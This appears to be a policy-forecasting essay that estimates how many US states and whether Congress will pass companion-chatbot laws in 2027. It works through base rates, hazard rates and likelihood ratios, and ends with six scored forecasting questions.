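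WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. But chatbots weren't the main AI issue. Curi's *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (2026) reports that a Democratic group planned to spend $4 million in four close House races on advertisements attacking Republicans who had voted to block state AI laws. Voters in those districts told the group's pollsters that they cared more about efforts to block state laws than about data centres.

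Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027, which gives them the power to demand documents and testimony. The law firm WilmerHale expects more investigations and advises companies to check their exposure in states with new attorneys general. Investigations of chatbots may come later, though. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts legislators' promised inquiries into ten categories, including Nvidia, data centres and surveillance, but none is about chatbots or children.

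No earlier election shows how long a campaign issue like this takes to produce a law. Regulators hurried to respond to the fake Biden call because an election was under way, not because candidates were campaigning on the issue.

### How the signs performed in past cases

The table shows which signs were visible before the first binding rule in each case. For American companion chatbots, that rule is New York's law of May 2025.

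| Sign | Duplex | Fake Biden call | US companions | Chinese companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with power to act | Hardly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Bill, inquiry or draft rule that fitted the product | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint letter from attorneys general | No | Yes | Not yet | Not applicable |
| Lawsuit over a death | No | No | Yes | Only abroad |
| Claims survived a motion to dismiss | No | No | Too late to matter | Not applicable |
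| Leaked company rules | No | No | Not yet | None known |
| Company safety change | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet |
| Heavy news coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly of foreign cases |
| First clear sign | Criticism, May 2018 | FCC inquiry, November 2023 | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Draft rules, December 2025 |
| Months from first sign to binding rule | No rule followed | 3 | 7 | 3½ |

Duplex showed signs of a coming outcry but not of a coming law. In the table, all three cases that ended in a rule had a proposal that fitted the product, and the one case that didn't had no such proposal. However, the table leaves out cases that would break this pattern. The FCC's 2024 plan to make callers disclose AI voices also fitted the product, but it has not led to a rule.

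The gaps in the last row depend on which event is counted as the first sign. If the first sign of the robocall ruling was the news about fake kidnapping calls, the gap was ten months instead of three. If the first sign of China's rules was Garcia's lawsuit, the gap was about 18 months.

Four cases are too few to weight these eight signs reliably, because many different sets of weights would fit all four cases perfectly but give different predictions for the next product. The precise weights in any published backlash score are therefore mostly guesses.

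### Signs of lost customers

The earliest measurable sign of a market backlash would probably be a rise in churn, the share of customers who cancel in a given period. Suppose Tansy, the invented bedtime app, normally loses 5% of its subscribers each month and replaces them. If churn rises to 7% and new sign-ups stay the same, Tansy will have about 10% fewer subscribers after six months, enough to meet the size test for market backlash. The company could see the rise in the first month or two, but outsiders would have to rely on app-analytics firms and financial reports.

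Churn is misleading when nobody asks users why they left, which is the problem with interpreting Character.AI's loss of users. Tansy would need an exit survey that separates users who found the voice unsettling from those who left because of the price or because the app had become less affectionate.

Business customers' objections to human-like AI can show up in contracts and tenders. A hospital or public agency might add a contract term that bars a bot from using a human name or claiming to have feelings. Public bodies often publish their tenders, which can make such terms visible. Insurers file many of their policy forms with state regulators, and wording in those forms that singles out companion products or simulated relationships, instead of AI in general, would be a warning sign.

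### A ranked list for 2027

Signs rank higher if they came shortly before a rule and rarely gave false alarms. The thresholds are matters of judgement, and a forecaster should set them before the year starts.

| Rank | Sign | Threshold | Warns of | Reason for rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A regulator applies an existing law | One formal document stating that a law in force appears to cover a human-like feature | Binding rule | Came three months before the robocall ruling, and needs no vote in a legislature |
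| 2 | A bill advances | Two-thirds of one chamber approves limits on human-like features that cover the leading assistants | New law | Gives fewer false alarms than new bills do, though governors have vetoed some |
| 3 | States sue | Five more states sue within six months over simulated feelings or dependence | More suits, then a settlement | Each suit is already a restriction of sorts, but changes to products can take years |
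| 4 | Companies want rivals bound | Two large developers publicly support the same legal limit on human-like design | New law | Weakens the organised opposition, but Adam's Law is the main precedent |
| 5 | An adult's death reaches trial | A judge sends to a jury a claim that human-like design contributed to it | Limits for adults | Would be new, whereas another suit over a teenager adds little to the 75 or more already filed |
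| 6 | Churn rises | Two percentage points above normal for three months, with a human-like feature as the main reason given | Lost customers | Measurable early, but no past case has tested it |
| 7 | News or opinion shifts | Coverage triples in a month, or answers to a repeated poll question move ten points in a year | Outcry | Duplex had the coverage and no law followed |

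## Turning the signs into probabilities

A forecaster needs a starting estimate before adjusting it for warning signs. The usual starting point is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class, and choosing them is often harder than calculating the rate. For an outcome that can happen only once in each case, such as a state passing its first companion-chatbot law, the useful base rate is a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a period, given that it has not happened yet.

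### How many states will follow in 2027

New York and California had companion-chatbot laws by the end of 2025. Ten of the other 48 states passed their first in 2026, so the hazard was 10 ÷ 48, or about 0.21. If the hazard stays the same, about eight of the remaining 38 states (38 × 0.21) will follow in 2027.

One year of data is too little to estimate the hazard that precisely. Forecasters often allow for this with a uniform prior, which treats every hazard between 0 and 1 as equally likely before they see the data. The average estimate after seeing the data is the number of adoptions plus one, divided by the number of states plus two. Here that is 11 ÷ 50, or 0.22, and 38 × 0.22 gives 8.4 states.

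The estimate of 8.4 states is uncertain for two reasons. Even if the hazard were known, chance would make the total vary, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 states. Uncertainty about the hazard itself has a standard deviation of 2.2. Because the squares of these figures add, the combined standard deviation is about 3.35. The total should fall between about 4 and 13 states with 80% probability.

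Published counts of these laws differ, so it is worth checking how much the answer depends on them.

| Laws counted | States with one before 2026 | First laws in 2026 | Hazard | States left | Expected in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 10 | 0.21 | 38 | 7.9 |
| The same, with a broader count for 2025 | 5 | 10 | 0.22 | 35 | 7.8 |
| Companion or mental-health chatbots | 7 | 13 | 0.30 | 30 | 9.1 |
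| Companion chatbots, if all twelve states were new in 2026 | 2 | 12 | 0.25 | 36 | 9.0 |

The second row uses the Future of Privacy Forum's count, which includes New Hampshire, Utah and Maine among the states that passed chatbot laws in 2025. The third adds Illinois and Nevada, which regulated AI therapy that year, and three states that Tobey and colleagues say followed them, on the assumption that all three acted in 2026. The last row uses MultiState's count of twelve for 2026 as reported. All four answers fall between 7.8 and 9.1.

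The choice of years matters much more. In 2025, only 2 of 50 states passed a first law, a hazard of 0.04. Pooling both years gives 12 first laws in 98 chances, a hazard of 0.12, which implies fewer than five new states in 2027. Using 2026 alone assumes that the jump will last. It probably will, because legislators now have laws to copy and far more lawsuits to cite, but that is a judgement the formula can't test.

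Counting bills instead of states gives a rough check. Miller (2025), in *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs*, reported that state legislators introduced more than 210 bills on private-sector AI in 2025 and enacted fewer than 10% of those the Future of Privacy Forum tracked. About a tenth of the chatbot bills passed in 2026, so chatbot bills don't seem unusually likely to succeed. If legislators file another 126 and a tenth pass, 12 or 13 will become law, but some will be in states that already have a chatbot law.

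### Calendars, copying and Congress

Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they had little chance to act in 2026. Leaving them out of that year's calculation raises the hazard to 10 ÷ 44, or 0.23. All four meet in 2027, so adding them back brings the expected number of new states that year to 8.6.

The legislative calendar also shows when to revise the forecast. Nebraska was the fourth state to enact a chatbot law in 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), published on 20 April. Nine of the year's ten new states had enacted their laws by the end of June. If only two or three new states have done so by July 2027, a forecast of eight or nine will almost certainly be too high. Some could still follow later in the year, because the legislatures of Pennsylvania, Michigan and several other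 states without a law sit for most of the year.

Imitation among states probably raises the hazard. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) found companion bills advancing in both Republican and Democratic states, so party control alone rules out few of the remaining 38. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that other states could adopt California's or New York's approach in 2027. The formula also treats states as independent. If they copy one another, the number that pass laws each year will vary more than the formula predicts.

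However, the states most willing to act may already have done so. Chatbot bills appeared in 37 states in 2026, and 25 of those still have no companion law. In some, such as Arizona, the governor refused to sign. Congress could also pre-empt state laws, but the leading House bill would let states go further than federal law, so this risk lowers the estimate by less than one state.

Together these adjustments point to about nine new states, with an 80% range of 4 to 15. All of them except the calendar correction, which is arithmetic, are matters of judgement. Someone who thinks the states most likely to act have already done so could reasonably forecast six.

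### A federal law by the end of 2027

The state calculation used dozens of similar cases, but Congress is a single legislature that has never passed a companion-chatbot law. A forecaster can start from a rough base rate and adjust it for each piece of evidence. The question is whether a federal law with at least one duty aimed at human-like chatbots used by minors will be enacted by 31 December 2027. A duty to tell children that a chatbot isn't human would count.

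Four prominent bills on children's online safety or AI imitation can supply a base rate for passage. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act within a year. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) has been pending since early 2022, the NO FAKES Act since mid-2024 and the GUARD Act since October 2025. One bill passed in a little over nine bill-years, so the rate is roughly 10% per bill per year.

Adjusting a forecast is easier with odds than with probabilities. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the law were coming, divided by how probable it would be if it weren't. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

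| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 0.11 | 10% |
| The House and Senate committees approved chatbot bills in 2026 | 2.5 | 0.28 | 22% |
| Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 | 1.5 | 0.42 | 29% |
| The two chambers still disagreed after months of negotiation | 0.7 | 0.29 | 23% |

The votes behind the first ratio are impressive. Two months before the House passed the KIDS Act, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the stricter GUARD Act, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, gives the vote as 22 to 0. In August, Virginia's advisory commission still listed the bill as only introduced, which was out of date. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation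 Clears Panel* reports that another Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals that month, some of them on chatbots.

A ratio higher than 2.5 would count some of this evidence twice, because the base rate already reflects bills like KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, which also won committee votes but haven't become law. The ratio for the elections is modest because President Trump would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto.

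The third ratio is below one because the dispute looks hard to resolve. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that members of both chambers will not compromise on the Senate bill's duty of care. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass KOSA by unanimous consent shortly before the October recess. Some members hoped to agree on a package after the elections, but this Congress has only about a month left.

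The estimate uses actual vote counts, but choosing the four bills and setting the three likelihood ratios took judgement. Lower ratios of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.5 reduce the result to 9%, while higher ones of 4, 2 and 0.9 raise it to 44%. A fair forecast is therefore about 25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 45%. A law that barred minors from AI companions or restricted simulated affection is perhaps half as likely as one that required at least disclosure.

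### The products that caused no trouble

The four federal bills, like the precedents on most such lists, are the ones people remember. Bills that died unnoticed are missing, so the true base rate may be lower, and this problem is much worse for products.

The five main precedents in the earlier comparison all became precedents because they caused a dispute. Four of them, all except Google Duplex, became subject to a binding rule, but that 80% rate is probably too high for human-like products in general.

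Many products with human-like voices appear never to have faced a rule that was aimed at the voice and went beyond disclosure. Apple's Siri has spoken in a human voice since 2011 and Amazon's Alexa since 2014. Satellite navigation systems have given spoken directions for decades, and Amtrak, the American passenger railway, has had a phone agent called Julie since 2001. Google's AI calls to shops and the voice modes in today's assistants are also examples. People have complained about some of these products, and in 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in a privacy case over Alexa's handling of children's recordings and other data.

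Adding the six to the original five lowers the base rate from four in five to four in eleven, or 36%. Another nine uneventful products, such as talking museum guides and characters in video games, would lower it to 20%. Nobody has a complete list of human-like products, so there is no correct final figure. The entries are also debatable. For instance, New York's second law will cover the assistants that contain voice modes, although it doesn't mention voices. Counting voice modes as restricted would raise the base rate to five in eleven.

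Splitting the list of products by purpose helps more than lengthening it. The American and Chinese companions both met restrictions, while only two of the other nine products did. Legislators make a similar distinction. According to MultiState, most companion laws exempt virtual assistants whose main purpose isn't companionship. The limited backlash against Siri is therefore weak evidence that Tansy, the invented bedtime app, will avoid trouble, and Character.AI's history is weak evidence that a booking agent will face it.

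The probability also depends on how much time is allowed for a backlash to appear. Replika had been available for more than five years when Italy acted against it, so someone who checked after two years would have recorded it as unrestricted. A new product that has caused no trouble so far is therefore weaker evidence than Alexa, which has been available for much longer.

The state forecast largely avoids this problem because its reference class includes every state, even those that did nothing. This is a good reason to prefer questions about legislatures, which can all be listed, to questions about "AI products".

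### How earlier forecasts did

In October 2025 Gluck told Miller, "I think that 2026 is going to be the year of chatbots." It was a good prediction. States had passed five chatbot bills in 2025, by Miller's count, and twelve states then enacted companion laws in 2026. But Gluck gave no number or test, so nobody can score the prediction, and three new laws might also have seemed to confirm it.

A more specific forecast in the same article was less accurate. Gluck expected states to keep moving from requirements such as risk assessments and audits towards transparency. Most of the 2026 laws fit that forecast, but California's second law requires assessments and audits, and New York's bans particular features. By October 2026, Gluck was telling Levy that states were moving beyond basic disclosure.

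Market forecasts can be just as hard to score. Forrester's *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026* predicted that 20% of people in Generations Z and Alpha would "succumb to AI companions" in 2026, which can't be scored without a definition of "succumb."

The best available expert forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) asked what share of American adults would say they used AI at least daily for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. The median expert expected 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040, up from 6% at the time. Steady growth to 15% by 2030 would be about 20% a year, putting the share at nearly 9% by the end of 2027. The experts evidently didn't expect laws or distaste to stop adults from using AI this way. The panel's published forecasts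 cover AI's progress, use and effects, and I know of no comparable panel or prediction-market forecast of companion-chatbot laws.

One of the panel's other forecasts has already come true. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had solved the one on the equations of fluid flow.

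The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. For the median expert that is (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so 0.16 is respectable. A quarter of the experts had given less than 30%, so they each scored worse than 0.49.

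A lucky guess can score well, so an average over many questions is a better measure of a forecaster's reliability than a single score. In this case the event came fourteen years before the deadline, but that is only weak evidence that the experts are also underestimating how quickly people will take up AI companions. Progress in mathematics doesn't depend on demand for companions.

### Six questions for 2027

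A useful forecasting question has a deadline and a test that two people who disagree about chatbots would apply in the same way. Such a test is hard to write even for statutes. Tobey and colleagues list Connecticut among the states whose laws cover any conversational bot, while Eichen, in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, puts only Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the broadest group. The state question below therefore counts both the broad laws and the narrower ones.

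Every question covers 5 December 2026 to 31 December 2027 unless the table gives other dates. For questions about counts and shares, the forecast is a middle estimate with an 80% range. For all other questions, the forecast is a probability, with the range of probabilities that reasonable inputs could produce.

| Question | Resolution criterion | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| How many more states will pass a companion-chatbot law in 2027? | A state with no such law on 31 December 2026 enacts one in 2027. The law must cover chatbots that sustain a human-like relationship and contain at least one duty aimed at human-likeness. | 9 (4 to 15) |
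| Will Congress restrict human-like chatbots for minors? | A bill becomes federal law with at least one binding duty aimed at human-likeness that protects users under 18. Disclosure counts. | 25% (10–45%) |
| Will a court block part of New York's second law? | A state or federal court orders New York not to enforce at least one of the law's feature bans or its age checks, even temporarily or only for some companies. | 33% (15–55%) |
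| Will a state limit human-like features for adults? | A state enacts a new law that limits simulated affection, claims of feeling or memory even for users whom the company has confirmed to be adults. Disclosure, and bans on claiming to be human, don't count. | 15% (5–30%) |
| What share of American adults will use chatbots for companionship? | The figure in the first Pew Research Center survey conducted in 2027 that repeats its February 2026 question. If none does, the question is void. | 5% (3–7%) |
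| Will a major product lose users because it seems human? | A product with at least 10 million monthly users loses 10% of its active users or revenue within six months, and a published survey or company evidence gives a human-like feature as a main reason. | 3% (1–10%) |

There is perhaps a 65% chance that someone challenges New York's law early enough in 2027 for a ruling that year, and a 50% chance that a judge then blocks some of it. Multiplying these two guesses gives a forecast of about 33%. The law's vague wording and its age checks for adults make a challenge more likely, but a judge could decide to wait until the attorney general has issued regulations. News of such a lawsuit would remove the first guess and raise the forecast to about 50%.

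Few American companion chatbot laws restrict what adults can use, but MultiState reports that some states apply restrictions to everyone to avoid checking ages. This is the most likely way for the question to resolve yes, because a legislature could restrict adults' chatbots without intending to. The criterion specifies confirmed adults to exclude rules that only give unverified users the children's version.

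The companionship question starts from a baseline of 4% in Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 people (Shimabukuro, 2026). Growth of 20% in a year would raise that figure to 4.8%. A result of 3% or less would be the first survey evidence that adults were turning away from AI companions, but sampling error or a small change in wording could also produce it.

The probability for lost users is only 3% partly because the test requires proof of why users left. Companies seldom publish exit surveys, so even a real market backlash might never meet the test. If an independent pollster began asking people every few months why they had stopped using a chatbot, a forecaster should raise the probability somewhat, even if users' behaviour hadn't changed.
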